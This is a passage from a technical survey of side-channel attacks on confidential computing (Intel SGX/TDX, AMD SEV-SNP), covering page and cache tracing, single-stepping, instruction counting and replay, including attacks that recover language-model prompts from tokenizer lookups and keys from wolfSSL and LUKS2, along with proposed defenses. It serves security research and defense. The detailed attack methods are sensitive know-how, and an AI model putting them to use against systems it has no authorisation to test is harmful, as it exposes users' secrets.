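Berthilsson and Gehrmann identified the important pages by how the interpreter used them. To run each opcode, the interpreter looks up its routine in a table and jumps to it, so a read of one page followed by a jump recurs throughout the trace. They used this pattern to identify the table's page correctly in every experiment. They found the interpreter's stack, where it keeps intermediate results, by looking for pages that it often both read and wrote close to those table reads.

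They then ran known opcodes on their own machine and recorded a fingerprint of each. During the attack, they interrupted the guest after every instruction, withdrew all of its pages, and recorded which pages the next instruction touched and how long it took. They split the trace at each read of the table and matched each segment to the closest fingerprint.

They measure accuracy as 1 − (E + M + I)/N, where N is the number of segments, E the number of wrong opcodes, M the number missed and I the number falsely inserted. By this measure, they recovered between 67% and 78% of the code in seven modules built from a chess engine, an encryption routine and a prime-number calculator. The longest trace had 126.5 million segments and an accuracy of 74%. An earlier attack on the same interpreter inside SGX recovered 28%, but the two figures are hard to compare exactly because the accuracy measures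 differ. In both studies, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of an operation count as the same opcode.

When the matching ignored instruction timing, accuracy fell by only 8–15%. Berthilsson and Gehrmann conclude that memory accesses alone would reveal much of the code, even without timing or single-stepping. Their test supports this for timing but provides little evidence for doing without single-stepping, because they still collected the page accesses one instruction at a time. With ordinary page faults, the host would miss repeated accesses to a page it had already made available.

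Single-stepping also made the attack very slow. Berthilsson and Gehrmann report a slowdown factor of 17,405, but their times for about seven million instructions (22.2 milliseconds normally and 38.7 seconds under attack) give a factor of roughly 1,740. A customer waiting for results would easily notice either slowdown.

### From pages to cache lines

Hornetz and colleagues traced a guest's memory accesses down to single cache lines, of which a page has 64, without single-stepping. They combined SEPTrace with a way to see which parts of a page the guest had used.

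TDX encrypts each VM's memory with its own key, and the upper bits of the physical address hold the key's number. If the host reads a guest's memory with the wrong key number, it gets only zeros. Hornetz and colleagues found that the time this read takes depends on whether the guest has read or written that cache line. The read took about 350 processor cycles when the guest had not touched the line. On the newest chip they tested, it took over 150 cycles longer if the guest had read the line, and longer still if the guest had written to it. Their method, Load+Probe, works from any core, including cores that never run the guest.

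A second method, TSX-Probe, relies on hardware transactions, which T-SGX had used to try to protect enclaves. The host reads a line of the guest's memory with the wrong key inside a transaction, and the transaction fails if the guest has that line in the core's smallest cache. The host can therefore tell whether the line is there without measuring time. In a third method, MWAIT-Probe, the host puts a core to sleep with an instruction that wakes it when another core accesses a chosen cache line. This also works for a guest's private memory, as Google's reviewers had suspected.

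The tracing tool, TDXRay, uses page faults to time its cache checks. It first blocks a target page. When the guest touches that page and faults, TDXRay unblocks it and blocks a second page, which the guest is known to use shortly afterward. The guest works on the target page undisturbed until it reaches the second page and faults again. The host then checks the target's cache lines before other activity can displace them.

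Hornetz and colleagues tested the methods on Intel's Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids generations of Xeon server processors. To compare the cache methods, they attacked an old version of the AES cipher that researchers often use as a benchmark, though OpenSSL disables it by default. This version looks up values in a table that occupies 16 cache lines within one page, so a page trace shows that the guest used the table but not which part. TSX-Probe identified the right lines in all 1,000 trials and took 89 milliseconds per trial. Load+Probe with an ordinary timer needed 20 times as many encryptions and succeeded in 99.4% of trials. The benchmark measures the quality of the signal and recovered only part of the key's first byte.

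### Why a tokenizer reveals the prompt

The study's main target was a language model. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number. Meta's Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

The tokenizer in llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, keeps its vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function turns a piece of text into a bucket number, and each bucket contains a short list of entries, which the tokenizer reads in order until it finds a match. In an example from the paper, the first two entries in bucket 2,813 are "PAINT" and "Hello", so the tokenizer reads both to look up "Hello". The two entries are on different pages. A host that knows where every entry is can identify the word from the two page accesses, even though the memory stays encrypted.

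The 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary are spread over 2,175 pages, so a page fault alone narrows a token to about 59 candidates on average. The order of pages within a bucket can narrow the choice further. The cache probe usually leaves only one or two candidates, because a cache line has room for little more than one entry. If two remain, the host can often choose between them by checking which one belongs to the bucket the tokenizer was reading.

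The cache probe depends just as much on the page faults, because the 2,175 pages contain about 139,000 cache lines, far too many to check after every lookup. The host uses the faults to determine which page to probe and when, and to separate one lookup from the next.

The host first has to find the 2,175 pages in the guest's memory. For a given vocabulary, llama.cpp always arranges the entries the same way, so the host knows which tokens share a page and only needs to locate one token per page. It does this by sending its own prompts to the model. If a second prompt repeats a word twice as often, the number of accesses to that word's page should double, and a prompt without the word should leave the page untouched. Hornetz and colleagues needed about ten seconds per page, or six hours in all, and located the pages with almost perfect accuracy. They describe ways to combine several words in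 one prompt, which would cut the number of prompts from about 4,000 to 120. The page locations stay valid until the model's process restarts.

### Five hundred questions and five hundred customers

After locating the pages, Hornetz and colleagues sent the victim 500 one-sentence questions from a public collection and traced each one once. The raw traces were noisy because a tokenizer tries many combinations of letters before it settles on its tokens, and each attempt leaves a trace, even if the text is not in the vocabulary. But the complete prompt usually appears somewhere in the output as one readable passage, which the team picked out using another language model, GPT5-nano.

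They scored each result by its edit distance from the original, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. To get the similarity, they divided this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1. In a second experiment, they traced 500 invented customer profiles and searched the raw output for exact copies of the secrets, without using a language model.

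| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions with less than 50% similarity | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize a question under attack | 62 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles that revealed all credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that revealed the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Many of the errors were trivial. For example, the Llama trace often turned "Ave." into "Ave/" in street addresses. A user would hardly notice the attack, since it delayed the answer by a fraction of a second.

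The experiments took place under conditions that favored the attacker. Hornetz and colleagues attacked prompts only on Granite Rapids, in a VM that had one virtual processor and ran a victim program to handle the prompts. The clock speed was fixed, and the accuracy figures assume that the host has already located the pages. A busy service would process many users' prompts at once on many cores, so the traces would overlap. The study does not show how well the attack would separate them.

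The models had only one billion parameters each, far fewer than commercial models, but this matters less because the attack targets the tokenizer, not the parameters. A larger model with the same vocabulary and tokenizer would leak in the same way. The host must know the vocabulary, which is public for most open models and usually stays the same when a company fine-tunes one in secret. The attack in its present form would not work against a company that built its own vocabulary and kept it private.

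### Why a GPU does not help

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that protects their memory from the host. Hornetz and colleagues ran their models entirely on the CPU, but the result should also hold for models on confidential GPUs, because the CPU normally tokenizes the prompt, and so leaks it, before the GPU starts work. In their online summary of the work, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) write that GPU confidentiality therefore "offers no protection".

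In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious remedy of moving the tokenizer to the GPU as well, and found that it made tokenization 632 times slower. GPUs are fast when they perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. But a tokenizer repeatedly joins neighboring pieces of text, and each step depends on the previous result, so most of the GPU would sit idle.

A program on the CPU also turns the model's answers from token numbers back into text by looking them up in a long list. Hornetz and colleagues expect this step to leak in a similar way but did not test it.

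### Reading a prompt from pages alone

*SparSEEty*, published in August 2026, recovers both prompts and answers from a TDX guest without probing the cache. It exploits the fact that some programs running a language model on a CPU read different weights depending on the text. Each layer of the model contains thousands of units called neurons, many of which output zero for any given token. These programs save time by not reading the weights that would multiply those zeros.

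A page trace can show which neurons were active, because the weights for one neuron usually take up 8 kilobytes, or two full pages. If the guest faults on one of those pages, the neuron was active. Each neuron gives the host one bit of information per token, so 15 neurons could in principle distinguish 2¹⁵, or 32,768, tokens, slightly more than the smallest vocabulary in the study. In practice the host needs more neurons, since they often fire together or rarely fire. Jo and colleagues watched up to 100 neurons in the first layer, chosen so that their combined pattern varied as much as possible from token to token.

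The attack locates the model's pages without sending any prompts. A confidential VM reads the model from a virtual disk that the host provides, so the host can see which part of the file the guest is loading. The guest copies the data from a buffer it shares with the host into private memory. The host blocks access to the buffer, waits for the guest to start reading it, and then blocks access to the pages that the guest has most recently claimed, so that the next page fault shows which page the guest is copying the data into.

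Jo and colleagues turned the pattern of neurons back into text by running their own copy of the model. At each position, the copy ranked all possible next tokens by likelihood given the text recovered so far. They tested the tokens in that order and accepted the first one that activated the same neurons. On five models with about seven or eight billion parameters, the recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely two texts match. Monitoring slowed the models by 3.7–7.2%.

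The errors can be hard to spot because the model fills gaps with plausible text. In one example with only 40 neurons, a question about "19 April 1984" came back as "19 April 2001".

This attack has different requirements from TDXRay's. The host needs the model's weights, but not the changes from a small private fine-tuning. The victim must also run on a CPU with the shortcut switched on. For the two of the five models that do not naturally produce many zeros, Jo and colleagues modified the software to discard the weaker half of the neurons' outputs. Running the whole model on a GPU would stop the attack. Moving only the busiest half of the neurons to the GPU protected one model almost completely, but the attack still recovered the full text from three of the other four. The victim had 16 virtual processors working in parallel, so a trace can still be useful when a guest uses several cores.

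### Hiding the lookups

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel and the large AI and cloud companies about TDXRay in November 2025. Neither Intel nor AMD treated it as a flaw to fix in its processors. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) both keep to the companies' earlier position, leaving software inside the VM to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The paper's cache methods use features of Intel's chips, but page faults are available on both platforms.

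For a tokenizer, following this advice means hiding which entry each lookup reads. Hornetz and colleagues put the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 into a data-oblivious map, a lookup table built on oblivious RAM. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower, depending on the maximum token length, but each still took only microseconds. The researchers judged the slowdown acceptable for short prompts because running the model takes much longer.

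That judgment assumes the model is slow. Hornetz and colleagues timed only the lookups, on a desktop processor. Lee and colleagues measured a complete service on TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which processes the prompt much faster. A better-tuned version of the same kind of map slowed their tokenizer by a factor of 19.3, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer.

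Lee and colleagues' own design, OTRO, reduces the delay with an older form of oblivious RAM. It stores the table in a secret random order, so the position of an entry reveals nothing about its content. Reading the same position twice would reveal that a token had occurred twice, so the tokenizer keeps each entry it has read in a small private store and searches the whole store at every lookup. If the entry is already there, the tokenizer reads an unused dummy position in the table to hide the repetition. When the dummies run out, the program has to shuffle the whole table again. This method is 114 times slower than an unprotected tokenizer, or 3.6 times slower without the shuffling.

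A tokenizer's table never changes while the model is running, so OTRO can keep several dozen copies in different random orders. While one copy is being reshuffled, the tokenizer uses another. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks and tokenizes the next chunk while the GPU works on the current one. For prompts of 100,000 words, three of the four models tested produced their first word 2–4% sooner than with the ordinary tokenizer, because the overlap saved more time than the protection added. For prompts of 2,000 words, the same three took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 stayed at least 1.4 times slower even on long prompts, because it processes them faster than the copies can be reshuffled. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

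The host can still see how long a prompt is. Lee and colleagues calculated that if the host knows the prompt is one of 20,000 it has on file, the length provides 8.75 of the 14.3 bits needed to identify it, which leaves about 46 candidates on average. OTRO protects only the table. Lee and colleagues do not try to defend against a host that measures the timing of individual instructions, and one comparison in their code still branches on secret data.

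Oblivious lookups would not stop *SparSEEty*, which reads the model's weights, not the tokenizer. Turning off the shortcut for inactive neurons would stop it, but would lose a speedup of up to a factor of two. The interpreter in Berthilsson and Gehrmann's study would need a different remedy, such as compiling the secret program to machine code in advance. Each kind of software needs its own protection, so developers have to know where theirs leaks.

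### Noticing the trace or preventing it

Hornetz and colleagues also suggest detecting the attack from inside the guest. Tracing causes extra page faults and cache misses, and TDX lets a guest use the processor's performance counters. A monitoring program in the VM could measure the normal counts for its workload and raise an alarm when they change. The team did not build or test such a monitor, a gap that the conference's reviewers also noted.

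A monitor would probably have the best chance of detecting an attack during preparation, because locating the vocabulary took six hours and made the model about ten times slower. Stealing a prompt afterward takes a fraction of a second, and the attack in *SparSEEty* slows the guest by an amount that could be mistaken for ordinary variation on a shared server. The Flashbots post proposes that the guest report its progress to an outside party, which could penalize the host for unexplained delays. This would detect single-stepping more easily than it would detect careful page tracing.

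Preventing the trace would require changes to TDX itself. Many confidential VMs keep a fixed amount of memory and never move to another machine, so they don't need the block call, but a guest currently cannot turn it off. Hornetz and colleagues propose a class of pages that the host cannot block for as long as the VM exists. This would stop SEPTrace but not the cache methods. To address those, they suggest that the processor take the encryption key into account when it searches the cache. The Flashbots post proposes restricting the block call to shared memory or setting a fixed memory limit for each VM. It also proposes TDExit-Notify, a counterpart to AEX-Notify that would let a guest react to interruptions. Cloud providers and their customers cannot add any of this to the TDX module themselves, because the processor loads only modules that Intel has signed.

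## Single-stepping: interrupting an enclave after every instruction

A page trace shows which pages a program uses and in what order, but not what the program does while it stays on one page. A host can recover much of that detail by interrupting the program after every instruction. *SGX-Step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) presented a free tool that does this to SGX enclaves on ordinary Intel processors. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) presented a similar tool for AMD's confidential VMs.

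An interrupt aimed at an enclave can have three results. In a single-step, the enclave completes exactly one instruction between resuming and stopping again. In a zero-step, the interrupt arrives before the next instruction completes, so the enclave makes no progress. In a multi-step, the enclave completes two or more instructions, and the attacker doesn't know how many. In a single-stepping attack, the attacker produces a long series of single-steps, recognizes and discards any zero-steps, and avoids multi-steps altogether.

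With single-stepping, the host interrupts an enclave after every instruction, so it can count the instructions executed by counting interrupts. Earlier attackers had used timers to stop an enclave every few memory accesses, and the 2017 attack that watched a trigger page let hundreds of instructions pass before each interrupt. Frequent interrupts give the host more observations, but without single-stepping the number of instructions between them varies.

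### Making an imprecise timer precise

Intel processors have a debugging feature that pauses a program after each instruction, but SGX disables it for enclaves in real use. The host has to use the processor's timer instead, which seems far too imprecise. After setting the timer, the host must execute the instruction that resumes the enclave, and this can take thousands of processor cycles, with the exact number varying each time. The interrupt then has to arrive during the enclave's next instruction, which may take less than one cycle.

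SGX-Step first removes avoidable delays by letting an ordinary program set the timer and edit the page table without going through the operating system's kernel. Almost nothing then happens between setting the timer and resuming the enclave. The host finds a suitable timer interval beforehand by experimenting on its own test enclave, where it can see how far each run gets.

SGX-Step then lengthens the window in which the interrupt can arrive. Before each step, it clears the "accessed" bit in one of the page-table entries that lead to the enclave's code. SGX empties the translation buffer at every exit, so when the enclave resumes, the processor has to consult the page table to find the next instruction. It must also set the cleared bit, a rare case that it handles with a slow internal routine. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) measured the page-table lookup on an Intel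 Ice Lake processor at 666 cycles on average when the bit was clear and 27 cycles when it was already set. The enclave's instruction can't finish until the lookup does, so even a simple addition takes hundreds of cycles, and an interrupt that arrives during that time takes effect right after the instruction.

The timer interrupt's arrival time varied with a standard deviation of 73 cycles. If the arrival times follow a normal distribution, a 500-cycle window centered on the average would contain 99.94% of them, and a 27-cycle window would contain only about 15%.

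The host can also use the accessed bit to detect zero-steps. The processor sets the bit only if the enclave has completed at least one instruction, so a bit that is still clear means a zero-step. But the host can't tell from the bit whether the enclave completed one instruction or two. It therefore sets the timer slightly early, because it can try again after an early interrupt, while a late one would make its instruction count wrong. In the original tests, on enclaves that ran several hundred thousand instructions, more than 97% of interrupts produced single-steps and the rest produced zero-steps.

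Researchers used SGX-Step for years before anyone fully explained its accuracy. They knew the accessed bit revealed zero-steps, but Constable and colleagues found that the tool works because clearing the bit causes a delay. An existing enclave can't prevent this delay, because SGX has to empty the translation buffer for security.

### A password, one letter at a time

SGX-Step comes with a demonstration enclave that checks a password. Its comparison function stops if the guess and the password differ in length. Otherwise, it compares them letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. Programmers often write comparisons this way to avoid checking the rest of a guess that is already wrong.

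Suppose the secret is "turnip". Any guess that doesn't begin with "t", such as "aaaaaa", fails at the first letter. When the host tries "taaaaa", the function runs its loop once more, and the host counts a few more instructions on the function's page. The host keeps the "t" and moves on to the second letter. It needs at most 26 guesses for each letter, or 156 for the whole word. Without the leak, it would have to search 26⁶, or about 309 million, combinations. The host can find the secret's length in the same way, since a guess of the wrong length never reaches the loop.

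An attacker who looked for the same difference by timing the whole call would have to repeat each guess many times and average the results. A processor that runs three billion instructions a second executes three of them in a nanosecond, and the call's running time ordinarily varies by much more than that. A host that counts instructions needs to try each guess only once.

Intel's own software kit for building enclaves had a flaw of this kind. One of its safety checks measured the length of a string at an address supplied by the host, reading bytes until it reached a zero. The host could point the check at memory inside the enclave and count how many bytes it read, which revealed where the next zero byte was. According to Constable and colleagues, this was enough to recover complete AES keys.

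### Counting instructions within a page

*CopyCat* (Moghimi, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2020) developed instruction counting into a general method. The host uses page faults, as Xu and colleagues did, to follow the enclave to the function of interest, and only then starts single-stepping. After each instruction, it checks the accessed bits to see which pages the enclave used. This produces a page trace with one entry per instruction.

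Their simplest example is an if-statement whose two branches both call the same addition function. Let P be the page with the if-statement, S the page with the program's stack (its store of temporary values), and A the page with the addition function. An attacker who watches page faults sees P, S, A for both branches. After compilation, however, one branch was an instruction longer than the other, so a host that single-steps the enclave sees P, P, S, A for one and P, P, P, S, A for the other. Both branches can fit within one 64-byte cache line, so a cache attack would not reveal the difference either.

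The main target was wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that officially supports SGX. To sign with DSA, an older signature scheme, the library picks a secret number k and computes its inverse modulo a public number n. It computed the inverse with a variant of Euclid's algorithm that repeatedly halves and subtracts numbers, choosing each step according to which numbers are even and which is larger. The arithmetic functions it calls take up 2,895 bytes and can share a page, so page faults don't reveal which one the program called. But the number of instructions executed between calls depends on which branches the program takes.

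From these counts, Moghimi and colleagues reconstructed every branch. Repeating the same steps on the public number n gave them the inverse of k, then k itself, and finally the signer's private key. They recovered the key in all 100 attempts, each time from a single signature. The host stepped through only one function and let the rest of the program run at normal speed, so an attack took about 22,000 interrupts and 75 milliseconds, a delay that a user of an online service would hardly notice.

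Generating an RSA key is a harder target because the computation has no public input. An RSA private key is based on two large primes, p and q, whose product N is public. WolfSSL computed the inverse of q modulo p with the same leaky algorithm. The host can reconstruct both primes by guessing their bits from the lowest upward. At each position, only two of the four possible pairs of bits agree with the corresponding bit of N. The host runs the algorithm on each remaining guess and drops those whose branches differ from the ones it recorded.

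This worked for all 100 of the 2,048-bit keys that the team tried. On average, collecting the trace took about 106,000 interrupts and 365 milliseconds, and working out the key took 20 seconds. A program creates each RSA key only once, so an attacker with a noisy signal couldn't average it over several runs.

### How a few bits of each signature reveal the key

WolfSSL had better protection for ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA. Each ECDSA signature also needs a fresh secret number k, called a nonce, and one leaked nonce reveals the private key, as with EdDSA's session key. The library performed an addition and a doubling for every bit of the nonce, whatever the bit's value, so the host couldn't read the bits from the sequence of operations.

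A nonce can begin with several zero bits, and a routine that skips them reveals how many there are by finishing early. To prevent this leak, WolfSSL's developers made the routine perform dummy operations for the leading zeros. Moghimi and colleagues counted the instructions between visits to the page containing the doubling function and found that one transition took 49 instructions during the dummy operations and 46 during the real ones. From this difference, they correctly determined the number of leading zeros for all 10,000 signatures they traced.

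Knowing that a nonce begins with four zeros may seem harmless, since the rest of it remains secret. The danger comes from combining many signatures. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public number. Solving for the nonce gives

k = s⁻¹·h + s⁻¹·r·d mod n.

Everything here is public except k and d. A second signature adds a second equation but also a second unknown nonce, so more signatures alone don't help an attacker.

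The leading zeros change this, because a nonce that begins with four zero bits must be less than about one-sixteenth of the largest possible value. The host could test a guess at d by calculating k from it and checking that k is below this limit. The correct d always passes, while a wrong d gives an effectively random k, which passes one time in 16. With a 256-bit key there are about 2²⁵⁶ candidates for d, and testing them against 64 such signatures reduces their number by a factor of 16⁶⁴, which is also 2²⁵⁶. With a few more signatures, the correct key is almost certainly the only one left.

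Testing all 2²⁵⁶ candidates is infeasible, so the attacker uses the public values to construct a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, with about one dimension for each signature. The lattice is designed so that the unusually small nonces correspond to an unusually short distance in the grid. Efficient algorithms can find short distances in lattices of this size, and the result gives the nonces and the private key. A nonce wrongly classified as small can ruin the calculation, so exact counts are especially valuable.

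Only about one nonce in 16 begins with four zeros. The host must therefore collect more signatures than it uses, and it can choose between collecting more and computing more. Moghimi and colleagues reported how many signatures they needed for every attempt to succeed:

| Leading zeros required | Dimensions of the lattice | Signatures collected | Interrupts | Time to collect | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
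| 4 | 75 | 1,200 | 3.9 million | 13.3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 58 | 1,856 | 6.0 million | 20.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 46 | 2,944 | 9.6 million | 33.7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 7 | 42 | 5,376 | 17.5 million | 1 minute | 2 seconds |

The other libraries the team examined had similar weaknesses. Libgcrypt multiplied secret values in ECDSA by a random mask to protect them, but it inverted k without the mask and inverted the mask itself with the same leaky algorithm. OpenSSL used a constant-time routine in most places but kept an older one for one type of RSA key. For these two libraries, the team tested its key-recovery methods on simulated traces, not on a running enclave. Intel's cryptographic library also had branches that depended on secrets, but the team did not find a way to exploit them.

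### Timing each instruction

If both branches contain the same number of instructions and use the same pages at the same points, the host can't tell them apart by counting instructions, but it may be able to do so by timing each one. *Nemesis* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2018) showed how to do this. A processor completes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the delay before the host's handler starts depends on which instruction the enclave was executing. By single-stepping and recording each delay, the host gets a separate time for every instruction instead of only the program's total running time.

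The team tried this on Sancus, a research processor for small devices, and on SGX. One target was a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly checking which half of the remaining list could contain it. If the host can see the result of each comparison, it can work out where in the list the search ended.

Making the processor wait before it answers an interrupt, so that the total delay is always the same, isn't enough to protect an enclave. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020) gives an example in which an interrupt arrives just after a branch that depends on a secret, and the delay differs by three cycles between the two outcomes. Even if the processor hides this difference, the host can resume the enclave and measure how long it takes to finish, which is one cycle for one outcome and four for the other. The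 host can also count how many times it can interrupt the enclave before the enclave finishes.

On a large processor, the delay depends on much more than the kind of instruction. Constable and colleagues list other influences, including the values the instruction works on, page-table lookups and cache misses, so the delays contain more information but also more noise. *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes instruction timing as considerably noisier than the other signals available to a host, and reports that attackers usually measure a single instruction several thousand times. An attacker who relies on timing must therefore make the enclave repeat its work on the same secret. The host can often do this by restarting the enclave with the same input, but not when the program creates a new random key.

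Nemesis also can't distinguish two branches with the same kinds of instructions in the same order. *Frontal Attack* (2020) tells them apart using smaller differences in timing. An instruction's address in memory affects how the processor fetches and prepares it, which can slightly change how long it takes, and the two branches are at different addresses. Puddu (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, reports that these timings were detailed enough to extract encryption keys from an enclave.

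### Replaying one instruction

Skarlatos, Yan and colleagues (2019) found in *MicroScope* that the host can repeat a small part of an enclave's run without restarting the program. This gets around a trustworthy counter that lets the enclave process each input only once, which should otherwise make it fairly safe from attacks that need thousands of measurements.

The attack exploits the fact that processors, to avoid waiting, start on the instructions after a memory access while still looking up its address. If the lookup ends in a page fault, the processor discards the results of those instructions and executes them again once the operating system has handled the fault. The host therefore chooses a memory access shortly before the instructions it wants to study and makes its page unavailable. When the enclave attempts the access, the processor starts on those instructions, then discards their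 results because of the fault. The host resumes the enclave without restoring the page, so this repeats.

The enclave makes no progress during these zero-steps, but each attempt leaves traces in parts of the processor shared with other programs. The host can collect any number of measurements and average them, then restore the page to let the program continue. The target must be close to the faulting access, because the processor can run ahead only until it runs out of room for unfinished instructions.

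Skarlatos and colleagues tested the method on one of the noisiest side channels. Two programs running on the same core through Hyper-Threading share its arithmetic units, so one program's divisions take slightly longer while the other is also dividing. Attackers normally need many runs to learn anything useful from this delay. With replay, the team could tell from a single run whether the victim had executed as few as two division instructions. If only one branch of a program contains divisions, this reveals which branch it took. They also used replay to get a noise-free cache trace of the AES cipher from one run.

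Turning off Hyper-Threading would remove the division signal but not the host's ability to replay instructions. Other researchers have used zero-stepping to repeat measurements of the processor's power consumption, which depends partly on the data it is processing. Skarlatos, Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed a change to the processor, Jamais Vu, which detects discarded instructions and, when one comes back, holds it until the attacker can no longer force another replay.

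### Balanced code and constant-time code

Programs written in strict constant-time style resist these attacks best, because the host counts the same number of steps and sees the same pages whatever the secret is. They must also avoid instructions whose speed depends on the values they process. *Obelix* (2025) gives integer division as an example that a single-stepping attacker can measure. Even then, replay could amplify signals that constant-time code isn't designed to hide, such as power consumption.

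Many programmers have tried to make secret-dependent branches look alike, which is easier than removing them. Intel's guide for SGX developers recommended placing such branches entirely within one page, so that page faults would not reveal which one ran. Others added dummy work to the shorter branch. Both methods assume that the host can't see what happens inside a page.

Branches that match in the source code may also compile to different numbers of machine instructions, because a compiler only has to preserve the program's results. For instance, one branch may need an extra jump to get past the other. The branches in the CopyCat examples differed by only one to three instructions, too few for a programmer to notice in the source or detect by timing the program.

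Even counting the instructions in the compiled program isn't quite enough. Recent Intel processors can merge a comparison and the jump that follows it into a single operation. Moghimi and colleagues found that an interrupt never lands between the two parts of a merged pair, so the host counts them as one. But the processor doesn't merge a pair split across two cache lines. Two branches with identical instructions can therefore produce different counts because of where the compiler placed them. The effect is the same every time, so it adds no noise for the attacker.

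Automatic balancing has had trouble with such details. Moghimi and colleagues tested a compiler designed to withstand SGX-Step. It sends every branch through a shared page of jumps in random order and adds dummy instructions to even out the paths. Some paths still differed by one or two instructions. When the totals did match, the dummy instructions ran on the shared page and the real ones on another page, so an attacker could tell which path the program had taken by counting the steps on the shared page. *Obelix* shows that single-stepping also breaks Obfuscuro, an earlier system meant to disguise everything an enclave does.

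A compiler could make both branches use the same pages at every instruction, which would defeat counting. It would have to account for merged instructions and handle loops whose length depends on a secret. Even then, the small timing differences behind the Frontal attack might remain. Removing the branches is safer, and in cryptography this is often possible. For example, by Fermat's little theorem, a program can find the inverse of q modulo a prime p by computing q^(p−2) mod p. This needs only multiplications, which the program can carry out in a fixed pattern. The developers of wolfSSL changed their code after Moghimi's team reported the flaws, and OpenSSL and Libgcrypt adopted constant-time routines.

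Most other software has no such replacement. Moghimi and colleagues note that tools can check or generate constant-time code, but that it is still far from clear how well they scale to large programs. Puddu found that running a secret program through an interpreter inside a TEE, which is popular because it is convenient, exposes far more of the program's instructions than running it as machine code.

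Single-stepping also makes older side channels more precise, because the host can check the cache or the branch predictor after every instruction. The branch predictor is the part of the processor that guesses which way a branch will go, based on earlier branches. In 2020, Moghimi and colleagues considered its leaks relatively easy to stop, since a processor could clear the predictor's records whenever an enclave exits. But *TrEEStealer* (2026), a study of stealing decision-tree models from enclaves, reports that this protection is still not available on SGX systems in use.

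When Moghimi's team reported its attack, Intel acknowledged that the attack leaked information but did not change its advice on constant-time code. Intel later added AEX-Notify, an SGX feature that makes exact single-stepping harder.

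## Single-stepping confidential virtual machines

A host can single-step a confidential VM with the same timer it uses against an enclave, and the guest can't block the timer. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor regains control directly after each interrupt, and AMD has no known defense against stepping. On Intel's processors, the TDX module regains control first and can look for signs of stepping before it returns control to the hypervisor. Researchers have broken two versions of that check.

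### Stepping an AMD guest

Researchers tried timer-based stepping on AMD's SEV in 2021 but could not make it reliable. In *SEV-Step*, Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2023) made it reliable on SEV-SNP and released their tool.

As with SGX, the host must make the guest's next instruction slow enough for an imprecise timer to hit. Clearing the accessed bit had done this for enclaves, because SGX empties the TLB at every exit. AMD's processors can keep a guest's address translations between exits, so the team also tried emptying the TLB before each step. They tested both methods on a run of 4,000 instructions that do nothing:

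| Preparation before each step | Zero-steps | Single-steps | Multi-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,401 | 1,534 | 32 |
| Clear the accessed bit | 6,399 | 1,548 | 50 |
| Empty the TLB | 1,158 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Both | 1,116 | 4,000 | 0 |

Flushing the TLB was enough to make stepping reliable. Clearing the accessed bit made little difference, probably because the processor doesn't check the bit while the translation is still in the TLB.

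The host can also measure its steps more precisely than on SGX, where the accessed bit reveals zero-steps but not multi-steps. AMD's processors have a performance counter for completed instructions, and the host can set it to count only the guest's. The difference between the counter's values before and after the guest runs is the exact number of instructions in the step.

The host must also withhold some interrupts from the guest. A hypervisor normally passes timer interrupts to the guest, whose kernel runs a handler for each one. If the host passed them on during an attack, it would step through the handler instead of the program it wanted to observe. The team withheld these interrupts and saw no instability in the guest.

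Wilke and colleagues report that each step took about one millisecond. Berthilsson and Gehrmann, who used the same tool to recover WebAssembly code, later published timings that imply much shorter steps.

### Stealing a disk key

The team used the tool to steal the key to a guest's disk encrypted with LUKS2, a common disk encryption format on Linux. Customers often give the host an encrypted disk image, which the guest unlocks with a password that it receives only after attestation.

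Modern processors have AES instructions that use no lookup tables, so watching the cache reveals nothing about the key. Linux also includes a version of AES that does use tables. The header of a LUKS2 disk names the cipher, and nothing protects this header from changes, so the host edited it to make the guest use the version with tables.

This exposed only one of the disk's two AES keys. One key encrypts the data, and the other makes the encryption of each block depend on its position on the disk. For the position key, Linux uses the fastest AES implementation available, whatever the header specifies. The host therefore also reported to the guest that the processor had no AES instructions. SEV-SNP checks what the host reports about the processor, but allows the host to report these instructions as missing. A customer can detect this through attestation, but only by insisting on a value that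 requires the AES instructions.

While the guest was opening the disk, the host followed its page faults to the AES code and then began single-stepping. The attacker had worked out from the code how many instructions came before each table lookup, so the host could use its step count to predict the next one. The host filled part of the cache with its own data just before each lookup, and after it checked which of the table's 16 cache lines the guest had used.

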